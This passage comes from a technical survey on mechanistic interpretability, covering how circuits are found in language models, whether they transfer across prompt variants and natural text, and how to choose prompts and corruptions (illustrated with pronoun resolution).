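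In another test, they added the edges classed as specific to one band back to the strict core. Accuracy on other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. This may be less striking than it seems, because the added edges probably included some that two, three or four conditions share. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The transfer of whole circuits is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

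One-way differences appeared here too. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger and tended to contain more of the other circuits' edges, which could explain the asymmetry even if the mechanism is the same.

Frequency does affect when the models' predictions at intermediate layers settle on the final answer: after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. This delay appears in both the full models and the circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues don't know the cause. "The same mechanism" here means that the same edges suffice, even if the model reaches the answer later for some words.

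### The agreement task and a positive control

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using nouns from different frequency bands and placing a noun of the opposite number closer to the verb than the subject was. Circuits from different bands again overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered most or all of the circuits' accuracy, with model averages from 99.6% to 103.8%. Only Pythia-410M's circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band, of 1.9 percentage points.

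The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger this time. The asymmetry in transfer also reversed in four of the five models, so it isn't a general effect of rare words. These results support the view that circuit size caused the asymmetry on the copying task.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model must copy a word from the prompt if the prompt begins with one cue, and if it begins with the other, give the answer memorised in training for the final query word and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules clearly relied on different components.

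In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and had a two-choice accuracy of 0.999 on each other's data, compared with 0.211 and 0.577 for circuits for different rules. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms. But the two rules in this control share very little, so it's less clear whether the procedure would detect a smaller difference in a pretrained model.

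Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether activations are interchangeable across bands. They copied the activation at the end of one prompt into a prompt from another band, at the layer where copying worked best. In models with more than 70M parameters, the output followed the copied activation in at least 94% of cases. However, the best layer was usually close to the output (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B), where the activation probably already contains the answer. The test is therefore better evidence of how the models represent the answer than of how they find it.

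### How a loose evaluation hides missing edges

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

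The difference was largest for the strict core in Pythia-1.4B. Its accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 85 percentage points higher at the source level. The smallest difference, in Pythia-70M, was 22 points. Source-level evaluation could therefore make almost every circuit appear to transfer, because it supplies the edges that a circuit lacks.

### Tracing a circuit from one prompt

ACC++, a method from Franco and colleagues, finds a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts is unnecessary. It uses one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, and it explains why each attention head attends where it does.

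A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $x_d$ is the residual stream at the token that attends, $x_s$ is the residual stream at the token it attends to, and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits the score into separate channels:

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

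Each channel $k$ compares one direction $u_k$ at the first token with one direction $v_k$ at the second, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. What an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The tracing then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer.
2. For each attention head among them, rank the candidate signals by how much they contribute to the head's attention on a token.
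3. Subtract the highest-ranked signals one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent these signals.

This method doesn't require choosing a corrupted prompt, but it still compares the head with an alternative. Subtracting a signal sets it to zero, and the ranking starts from a state where all scores are zero and the head attends equally to every available token. The threshold for which attention weights need explaining is also a multiple of the equal-attention weight. For the indirect-object task the multiple was 2.5, so the threshold at the fifteenth token is 2.5/15, or about 0.17.

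The baseline is therefore a head with no preference, whereas a patching study would compare against the same head on another sentence. Like zero ablation, this baseline can make signals seem important even if they are the same on every prompt, such as one that marks where names usually occur. The method also traces only what directs attention, not what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

### Circuits grouped by name order or by wording

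Franco and colleagues traced indirect-object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, using only prompts the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges, each paired with the direction it uses, and grouped circuits whose sets overlapped heavily.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for prompts that mention the indirect object first and one for prompts that mention the subject first. Wording made little visible difference there, but in Pythia-160M the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. The same prompts can therefore produce fairly similar circuits in one model and varied circuits in another, and a researcher can't tell which from the prompts alone.

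Name Mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 groups, but the signals that direct its attention from the last token are very different. In one circuit for the subject-first order, four heads mark the indirect object with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object comes first, the descriptions refer to more general cues, such as repeated or parallel structure. These descriptions come from one representative prompt for each order, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

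They conclude that the two orders rely on different mechanisms for identifying the indirect object. The finding for head 9.9 also fits a single mechanism that uses one signal for "first" and an opposite one for "second", because the head would still receive different inputs in the two orders. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-Inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that reversing this position reverses the model's preference. Such a mechanism wouldn't necessarily explain the two groups, however, because they depend on which directions the circuits use as well as on the signals' values.

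Rai, Geva and Yao report transfer scores for the same two orders in GPT-2 small. They found these circuits by patching each edge directly instead of estimating its effect.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on indirect object first | Faithfulness on subject first |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Subject first | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Only the edges found on subject-first prompts are sufficient for both orders. A shared set of edges, some of which matter mainly in the subject-first order, would explain this result better than two entirely separate mechanisms, which would probably not produce it.

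Franco and colleagues also found that the multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components, but partly different signals, when it performed the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language.

### What overlap and transfer can show

Much of the disagreement among the three studies comes from what they varied in the task. Changing word frequency leaves the copying rule the same, whereas adding people, moving the relevant box or reversing the names gives the model different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues had good reason to expect one mechanism, and Rai, Geva and Yao had reason to expect more variety.

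The search methods also leave different gaps. ACDC keeps as many edges as its threshold requires, and for the Pythia models this averaged between 3% and 31% of the graph. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG circuits to the size of the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models above 70M parameters. EAP-IG's ranking of edges may therefore cause some of the gaps in its circuits, although Rai, Geva and Yao's EAP-IG circuits usually did well, by a different measure, on the prompts used to find them.

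How well a circuit appears to transfer also depends on the measure. A circuit can lose 40% of the logit difference and still rank the right token first on every prompt, which would be a large shortfall by Rai, Geva and Yao's measure but a perfect transfer by accuracy.

Low overlap means only that two searches selected different edges. It has to be compared with the overlap between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, which was 0.58 in one study and as low as 0.385 in another. Even when overlap is well below the level for repeated searches, the edges may still be interchangeable. In the 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish the two cases.

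A failed transfer is more informative because it shows that the circuit lacks something the other variant needs under the chosen ablation. The failure can be attributed to the model only if the circuit works well on its own prompts, repeated searches fail in the same way, and the failure persists when both circuits are allowed more edges. Failure in both directions is harder to attribute to one weak or small circuit, but the results for names and letters in GPT-2 small show that the choice of prompts can still be responsible.

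When a circuit found on one variant works on another but not the reverse, the first variant's mechanism may include the second's, or the first circuit may just be larger or more faithful. Researchers could test this by comparing circuits with the same number of edges, and then circuits with the same faithfulness on their own prompts. If transfer is still one-way in both comparisons, it becomes more plausible that one variant involves an additional step.

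Successful transfer also doesn't show that a circuit handles both tasks in the same way. The mixed circuits worked on two tasks because they contained edges for both. An edge-level test preserves everything that an edge carries, so a circuit would pass even if it sent different signals through the same edges for each task. Head 9.9 may receive different signals for the two name orders. Inserting only those signals from one order into prompts with the other would show whether they are interchangeable or make the head attend to opposite positions.

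## Circuits found on ordinary text

Researchers wrote every variant in those transfer tests, so the tests could reveal only differences that someone had thought to look for. Text from the web or real conversations doesn't have this limit, but it lacks most of the features that make templates convenient.

With a template, the researcher knows the right answer, can swap a word to get a matched corrupted prompt, and can average over hundreds of prompts in which little else varies. Ordinary text has words and constructions at roughly the frequencies found in the model's training data, and it elicits behaviours that nobody has thought to test. It also mixes cues. For example, a model may predict a name because the grammar calls for one, because the name has already appeared three times, or because the phrase is a cliché.

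Ordinary text is difficult to use mainly because a sentence from the web comes with no corrupted version. After "All's fair in love and", a model should predict "war", but nothing in the sentence indicates which word to change or which wrong answer to compare with "war". Replacing "love" with "cricket" both changes the topic and breaks the proverb. Researchers have avoided the problem by using an average or zero as the baseline, by tracing a prediction without any intervention, or by having a language model write the corrupted version.

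### One attention head across web text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a single attention head of GPT-2 small, 10.7, on OpenWebText, an open replication of the model's training data. They attribute most of what the head does to a process in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a word from the text will come next, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".
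2. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To measure how much this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered likeliest to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. The share explained is

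$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}},$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average KL divergence from the model's original predictions. The numerator applies when only copy suppression remains, and the denominator when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect. No sentence needs a partner.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Share of its effect explained |
|---|---|
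| It can only lower the logit of the token it attends to | 81.1% |
| It can only use the tokens likeliest to come next | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes, and little from where it attends. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the output most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of the effect. McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

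In the indirect-object circuit, this head is a Negative Name Mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer. On those prompts, it only makes the model's predictions worse. But on web text, the word that earlier layers are about to copy is often wrong, so suppressing it reduces the model's loss. The head also suppresses words other than names. An analysis of its weights found that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten the head suppresses most. The head also ranks first in GPT-2 small for suppressing the continuation of repeated random sequences, which earlier work had described as a separate behaviour.

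Copy suppression also helps explain why removing the Name Movers does so little damage. Once they stop copying "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads.

The description of the head's role based on template prompts was accurate for those prompts but too narrow, and studying the head on web text corrected it. However, McDougall and colleagues knew which head to study because work on narrow tasks had already singled it out.

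### Feature circuits for clusters of predictions

Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of behaviour. They took text from The Pile, a large and varied collection, and proceeded as follows:

1. Keep the places where Pythia-70M confidently predicts the correct next token, with a probability above roughly 0.90 or 0.74, depending on the experiment.
2. Discard those where the same pair of tokens, the last one and the answer, has already occurred in the text, because the model could simply repeat it.
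3. Describe each remaining case by a vector of internal information, such as the activations of sparse-autoencoder features, their estimated effects on the answer, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
4. Group cases with similar vectors using a clustering algorithm.
5. Find a feature circuit for each cluster.

Zero replaces the corrupted prompt. For a feature $a$ and a text $x$, Marks and colleagues estimate

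$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. A positive value means that the feature helps the model predict it. Because the texts don't line up, they add up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for sparse autoencoder features than for a whole attention head, since most of these features are zero on most tokens. This reasoning doesn't apply to the error terms, which the circuits also include. A zero baseline also doesn't isolate a contrast between two outputs. A circuit for predicting "to" can include any feature that makes "to" more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary, whereas an agreement circuit explains only the choice between two verb forms.

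The procedure produced thousands of circuits. One cluster contains sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3", "Step", where the model predicts "4". Another contains places where "to" introduces an infinitive, as in "Reader bloggers are asked to". Marks and colleagues found distinct mechanisms within each circuit, although each cluster looked like a single behaviour. For sequences, the model combines general features for succession with narrow ones that detect a repeated pattern around a particular number. For "to", some features respond to words that an infinitive can follow directly, such as "asked". Others respond to an object between the verb and "to", as in "he would like Britain to".

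Clustering by internal similarity therefore didn't guarantee one mechanism per cluster, and only inspecting the circuits revealed this. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an important open problem. They measured the faithfulness of their agreement circuits, but the evidence for the cluster circuits is mainly examples that make sense to a reader.

### Tracing a prediction without patching

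Like the single-prompt tracing of Franco and colleagues, the information flow routes of Ferrando and Voita need no corrupted partner. They are also fast, taking 5 seconds where ACDC takes 8 minutes for a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts. At each point where vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ add up to $y$, the importance of $z_j$ is its share of the total proximity, with

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right).$$

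If three components add 3, 2 and −1 to a single coordinate, the sum is 4, the proximities are 3, 2 and 0, and the importances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A component that opposes the sum gets zero importance, even though removing it would change the result. The method could therefore underrate heads that suppress what other heads have written, such as head 10.7.

On the greater-than task, Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important on ordinary prompts were also important when the start year ended in 01, as in the corrupted prompts Hanna and colleagues had used. When the year ended in 00, the known greater-than heads became less important. They point out that 01 still requires a comparison, since 00 would be a wrong answer. They call patching fragile because its result depends on choices like this one.

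The first finding is compatible with the published circuit because, as with the Previous Token heads, a head can contribute as much when it copies 01 as when it copies 32. The missing comparison could explain the drop with 00, but so could tokenization. Since "1700" is normally a single token, these heads may have had no separate two-digit token to read.

Ferrando and Voita applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages. Attention heads that attend to the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers. Other heads, mostly in early layers, combined the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. Researchers would not find these word-combining heads using datasets that contain only single-token words.

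More surprisingly, the model's representation of the first full stop in a text stayed almost unchanged through most layers, and the model handled it like the start-of-text marker when processing later tokens. This happened even when the full stop was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". It would be hard to think of a template to test for this before seeing it happen.

The importance of individual heads also varied with the kind of text. The heads most important for addition were among the least important on C4, and some heads were active for addition but not for subtraction. A search that uses only general web text could therefore miss components that a narrow task depends on.

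*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how models handle several languages, used information flow routes and path patching. It reports that information flow routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits, although both methods supported its main claims.

### Editing prompts from real conversations

A language model can also write the counterfactual prompt that ordinary text lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system from researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program that investigates unexpected behaviour in real conversations. Its explanations are claims about which part of a prompt causes a behaviour, and it doesn't look for circuits or explain the model's internal computation.

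CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of user conversations. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation of the behaviour.

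In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. The names apparently caused the error, since the arithmetic was the same.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. One answers questions about an activation, one describes it in prose, and one lists its active sparse-autoencoder features. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, had to judge from a conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved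 by 15 or less.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The tool that writes prose produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

This is a warning against inferring causes from the labels of active features on a single natural prompt. It isn't evidence against circuits found by patching, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other interventions, which could have nearly amounted to running the experiment itself.

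The edits could still be useful for circuit discovery. The two versions of the randomNum prompt form a clean and a corrupted prompt with a known effect on behaviour, which ordinary text usually lacks. But the error appears within a long response, so a researcher would first have to choose the token at which to measure it. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause. Wu and Barez had a simpler problem because they used multiple-choice questions, and one generic question could replace any other.

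### Do circuits from templates work on natural sentences?

Direct comparisons between circuits found on templates and circuits found on natural text are rare. The ideal study would search for a circuit on templates, search again on natural sentences that elicit the same behaviour, and test each circuit on the other's data. Two recent studies do part of this by testing template circuits on natural text.

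Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit did almost as well on 80 Wikipedia sentences as on its template. They paired each sentence with a handwritten version that had the opposite grammatical number, used only single-token subjects and verbs, and changed past-tense verbs to the present tense.

The Wikipedia sentences differ from the template more in vocabulary than in structure. The template's subjects are people, such as guards and doctors, while the Wikipedia sentences have subjects such as "origins" and "symptoms". But nearly all the examples with plural subjects begin as the template does, with "The", a noun and a preposition, as in "The origins of Imagism are". The result is good evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on particular nouns, but weaker evidence that it works across the variety of sentences in ordinary text.

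Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", they promote "B". Xu identified them on sequences of random tokens, by how strongly each head attends to the token after the earlier "A". This method found four heads in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. Setting their outputs to zero on OpenWebText, at positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, reduced accuracy at those positions 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. The heads found in Pythia-410M also mattered on natural text.

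The test supports a weaker claim than Xu's conclusion that the same circuit carries out induction on real text. The selected positions mix several behaviours, because a token such as "the" will often have appeared before and a model can predict it without induction. The ratio also depends on which random heads are used for comparison. On the synthetic sequences, removing the four heads had only 1.4 times the effect of removing the random ones. In a related check on the same model, removing different random selections of heads left accuracy between 3.9% and 15.6%, compared with 4.8% for the intact model.

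Both studies show that the template circuits still matter on natural sentences, but neither searched for a circuit on those sentences. A second search there might have found further components that only ordinary text requires.

### Where the assumptions move

Clustering and automatic edits mostly move the researcher's assumptions to other parts of the procedure, starting with the filter that selects which predictions to study. Marks and colleagues kept only confident, correct predictions, which excludes the model's mistakes and most places where several continuations are plausible. By contrast, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced how features influence single predictions in 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and tried to avoid tokens that the model was almost sure of.

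GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each graph was, using handwritten criteria. The researchers reviewed the top 10 and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2 2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many active features relate to rivers, although the text never mentions water. In the other, which uses a sentence about an Academy Award, separate groups of features promote different award categories. Few people would have written a template for these behaviours, but their selection still depended on human judgments about what makes a graph interesting.

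The clustering measure also involves assumptions about which texts are similar. Two texts may have similar activations because they share a topic, but different gradients because the model predicts their next tokens differently. Marks and colleagues tried several kinds of vector and also had to choose the number of clusters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* instead groups prompts by their edge scores, but those scores already depend on the corrupted prompts.

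In CHIVE, the assumptions enter through what the screening model flags as unexpected and which edits the agent tries. For the evaluation data, language-model judges also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that seemed to have no coherent cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Karvonen and colleagues report that the main conclusions were the same without these filters. But a model may often behave in ways that look incoherent to a reader, and the filtered data underrepresent such cases.

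The edits' one advantage over an analyst's judgement is that new samples from the model determine whether an edit worked. A weak investigator can therefore miss a cause but can't make a wrong guess pass the test. Clustering has no equivalent check, because the algorithm divides any collection of texts into groups, whether or not the model processes those groups differently.

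## How to choose prompts and corruptions without assuming the answer

Whatever assumptions go into a set of prompts, a researcher can state them precisely enough that an experiment can contradict them.

### Letting the hypothesis choose the swaps

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test in which the hypothesis determines which activations a researcher may exchange. The researcher first states which feature of the input each important part of the model represents. If two inputs match on the feature a part represents, that part's activations on the two inputs should be interchangeable.

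Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher hypothesizes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher may not do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation may come from any input.

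The full test makes as many exchanges as the hypothesis permits:

1. Draw an input from the dataset.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each important part, draw another input that agrees on its feature, and use that input to compute the part's activation.
3. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it, with new inputs each time.
4. Give irrelevant parts their activations from random inputs.
5. Average the model's performance over many runs and compare it with that of the intact model.

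Any loss of performance counts against the hypothesis. Induction heads are usually described as matching the current token to an earlier copy. When Redwood Research tested this account in a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after several changes to the account, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

More detailed hypotheses allow more exchanges, so they are harder to satisfy. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, but a hypothesis combining them scored only 72%. It is unclear how high a score should be, and one of the method's developers later admitted confusion about what the percentages mean. The scores are easier to use for comparing hypotheses than for deciding whether to accept one.

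Causal scrubbing also depends on the dataset. If two features always coincide, they permit the same exchanges, so the test can't show which one the model uses. On the original indirect-object prompts, for example, it couldn't separate "the repeated name" from "the subject of the last clause". A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Causal abstraction, a related framework, also allows exchanges that should change the output and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of this framework.

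### Which known circuits pass statistical tests

Causal scrubbing tests an account of what each part does. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a set of edges meets three strict standards. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. Independence means that the score of the model with the circuit ablated is unrelated to the full model's score. Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To test minimality, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and checked whether removing a real edge had a larger effect than they saw for most of the added edges when each was removed.

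| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful because, according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges stand out from random ones. The induction results are also hard to compare with those for the two GPT-2 circuits, because Shi and colleagues used zero ablation for induction and corrupted prompts for GPT-2.

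The indirect-object circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the greater-than circuit did so on 7%. An equivalent circuit would do so on roughly 50%. This test is strict, because a circuit that is only slightly worse on every prompt fails completely. In a more lenient test, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But they include edges they don't need, since removing about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's edges, or half of the greater-than circuit's, hardly changed their faithfulness.

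A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data give no strong evidence against it, so a small dataset makes passing easier. All the tests also take the prompts and the ablation as given. On both GPT-2 tasks, ablating the whole model with corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating just the circuit. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Using the same ablation to find and test a circuit is consistent, but it can't show whether the result depends on that ablation.

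### Causes that a single exchange misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems with inferring causes from what changes after an intervention. The first is that when several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing them one at a time identifies none of them. For example, if Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock would shatter it, the bottle still breaks when only one of the rocks is removed.

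The same thing could happen in a model if one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and either one can fully activate a third neuron that promotes country names. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, ablating just one of the first two neurons seems to have no effect. Prompts with only one kind of term would show what each neuron contributes, so the choice of prompts can determine whether a search finds these neurons.

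Backup heads are a milder case because a researcher can find them by first removing the heads they replace. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that a large language model has fully redundant components that are active at the same time. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each still has a measurable effect.

Effects also don't always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking ensured survival, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second component that matters for the output while having little effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with a large effect on the output would miss the first component, and so miss where the second gets its information.

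Mueller found such a gap in one of Marks and colleagues' Pythia-70M circuits. A feature for continuing number sequences had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain how the model computes it. Mueller then used the feature's activation as the metric instead of the next-token prediction, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Another was for numbered citations, which may matter only because the sample contained many such citations.

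Mueller recommends keeping some of these local effects and using varied data to filter out components that matter only for a few inputs. Researchers should also activate components on prompts where they are normally inactive, because ablation alone can miss redundant causes.

### Four tests on a tiny network

A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" compares such tests on a network small enough to examine every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several circuits give the right answer on all four possible inputs. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026), scores these circuits with four kinds of patching.

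| Test | Run | Activations replaced | A good circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean ones | Restores the answer | Several perfect scores |
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted ones | Loses the answer | Several perfect scores |
| Completeness | Corrupted | All others, with clean ones | Leaves the answer unrestored | One circuit scores highest |
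| Independence | Clean | All others, with corrupted ones | Keeps the answer | The same circuit scores highest |

The sufficiency and completeness tests both restore clean activations, but the sufficiency test holds the circuit's neurons at stored values. The circuit's last neurons can then supply an already computed answer, whatever the rest of the network does. In the completeness and independence tests, the circuit's neurons recompute their values and respond to neurons outside the circuit, which probably explains why only these tests separated the candidates.

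Even the winning set of neurons had several versions with different edges but the same scores. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already questioned whether the usual criteria identify a unique explanation. In the XOR example, the dataset contains every valid input, so collecting more data of the same kind couldn't break the tie.

### A six-step procedure

These methods and the earlier cases suggest a way to choose prompts and corruptions. Each step guards against a particular failure but also has a drawback.

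| Step | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what varies and what stays fixed | Claiming that the circuit includes steps the prompts never vary | Little work, but it may show that the task is narrower than its name |
| 2. List rival rules and include prompts on which they disagree | Crediting the model with one rule when another gives the same answers | Prompts that separate the rules may be unusual |
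| 3. Use several corruptions that each change one variable | Confusing components that track different information | A separate search for each, with tokens that line up |
| 4. Add a corruption that changes many variables | Missing components that respond only to combinations | The result doesn't show what each component tracks |
| 5. Hold out prompts from a different generator | Mistaking a quirk of the template for part of the task | A second dataset, on which failures can have several causes |
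| 6. Report variation and the scope of the claim | Presenting one search's edges as the only circuit | Repeated searches and a more modest conclusion |

Gendered pronouns can illustrate the procedure. The design below is only an illustration, not an experiment with results.

### Steps 1 and 2: pronoun prompts and rival rules

Pronoun studies often use prompts that mention only one person. Conmy and colleagues describe prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". The corrupted prompt begins with "That person" instead. *APP* (2025) uses the same task and explains that "So" keeps the two prompts equally long. These prompts can help show how a model gets from a name to a pronoun, but not how it chooses between conflicting cues.

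A prompt with two people allows such conflicts: "The technician thought that she was late. The customer thought that he was early. The technician said that". The answer should be "she". The dataset varies the two pronouns, the technician's occupation and the order of the first two sentences. Every prompt has two people, uses only "he" and "she", and has the same sentence frame with a pronoun as the answer. The resulting circuit therefore couldn't show how the model handles "they" or decides that a pronoun comes next.

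The metric would be the logit difference between "she" and "he". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also compares only pronouns, because words such as "the" are sometimes more probable than the pronouns.

A researcher looking for rival rules can start with *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024), which used over 5 million prompts to test whether models reason about pronouns, repeat them or follow stereotypes. Trinley and colleagues turned these possibilities into three mechanisms: binding each pronoun to its person, copying the most recent pronoun, and using the stereotype for the occupation. A fourth rule would be to copy the first pronoun. The table shows what each rule predicts after "The technician said that", assuming the stereotypical technician is male.

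| Earlier sentences | Binding | Most recent | First | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician "he" | he | he | he | he |
| Technician "she" | she | she | she | he |
| Technician "she", then customer "he" | she | he | she | he |
| Customer "he", then technician "she" | she | she | he | he |

All four rules give the same answer on the first row, but every pair of rules differs on at least one of the others. Only the last row separates binding from copying the first pronoun. Trinley and colleagues always introduce the target person first, so their prompts don't separate these two rules. Their attention-head analysis gives some separate support for binding, since they found heads that retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as a unit.

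A model can also combine several rules. Trinley and colleagues found that no single mechanism explained the behaviour of the models they tested, but a mixture of their three mechanisms accounted for 91% to 99.5% of it. A researcher should therefore ask how much each rule contributes, not just which one fits best.

### Steps 3 and 4: narrow and broad corruptions

The next table starts from the prompt with the technician as "she" and the customer as "he", in that order.

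| Corruption | Rules whose prediction changes |
|---|---|
| Change the technician's pronoun to "he" | Binding, first |
| Change the customer's pronoun to "she" | Most recent |
| Replace "technician" with "nurse" throughout | Stereotype |
| Reverse the first two sentences | Most recent, first |
| Change the occupation and both pronouns | All four |

The first three corruptions each change one word or one repeated word. Reversing the sentences distinguishes binding from copying the first pronoun. By contrast, *Beyond Patching* replaces an occupation with "man" or "woman", which changes both the gender and the kind of evidence for it. A component found this way might respond to either change.

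Even a narrow corruption can have side effects. If "nurse" replaces "technician", the binding rule's answer is still "she", but a component that stores the pair "technician, she" will now store "nurse, she". Patching this component could disrupt how the model finds the technician's pronoun, even though it has nothing to do with stereotypes. The researcher should compare the component's effects under all five corruptions before naming its role.

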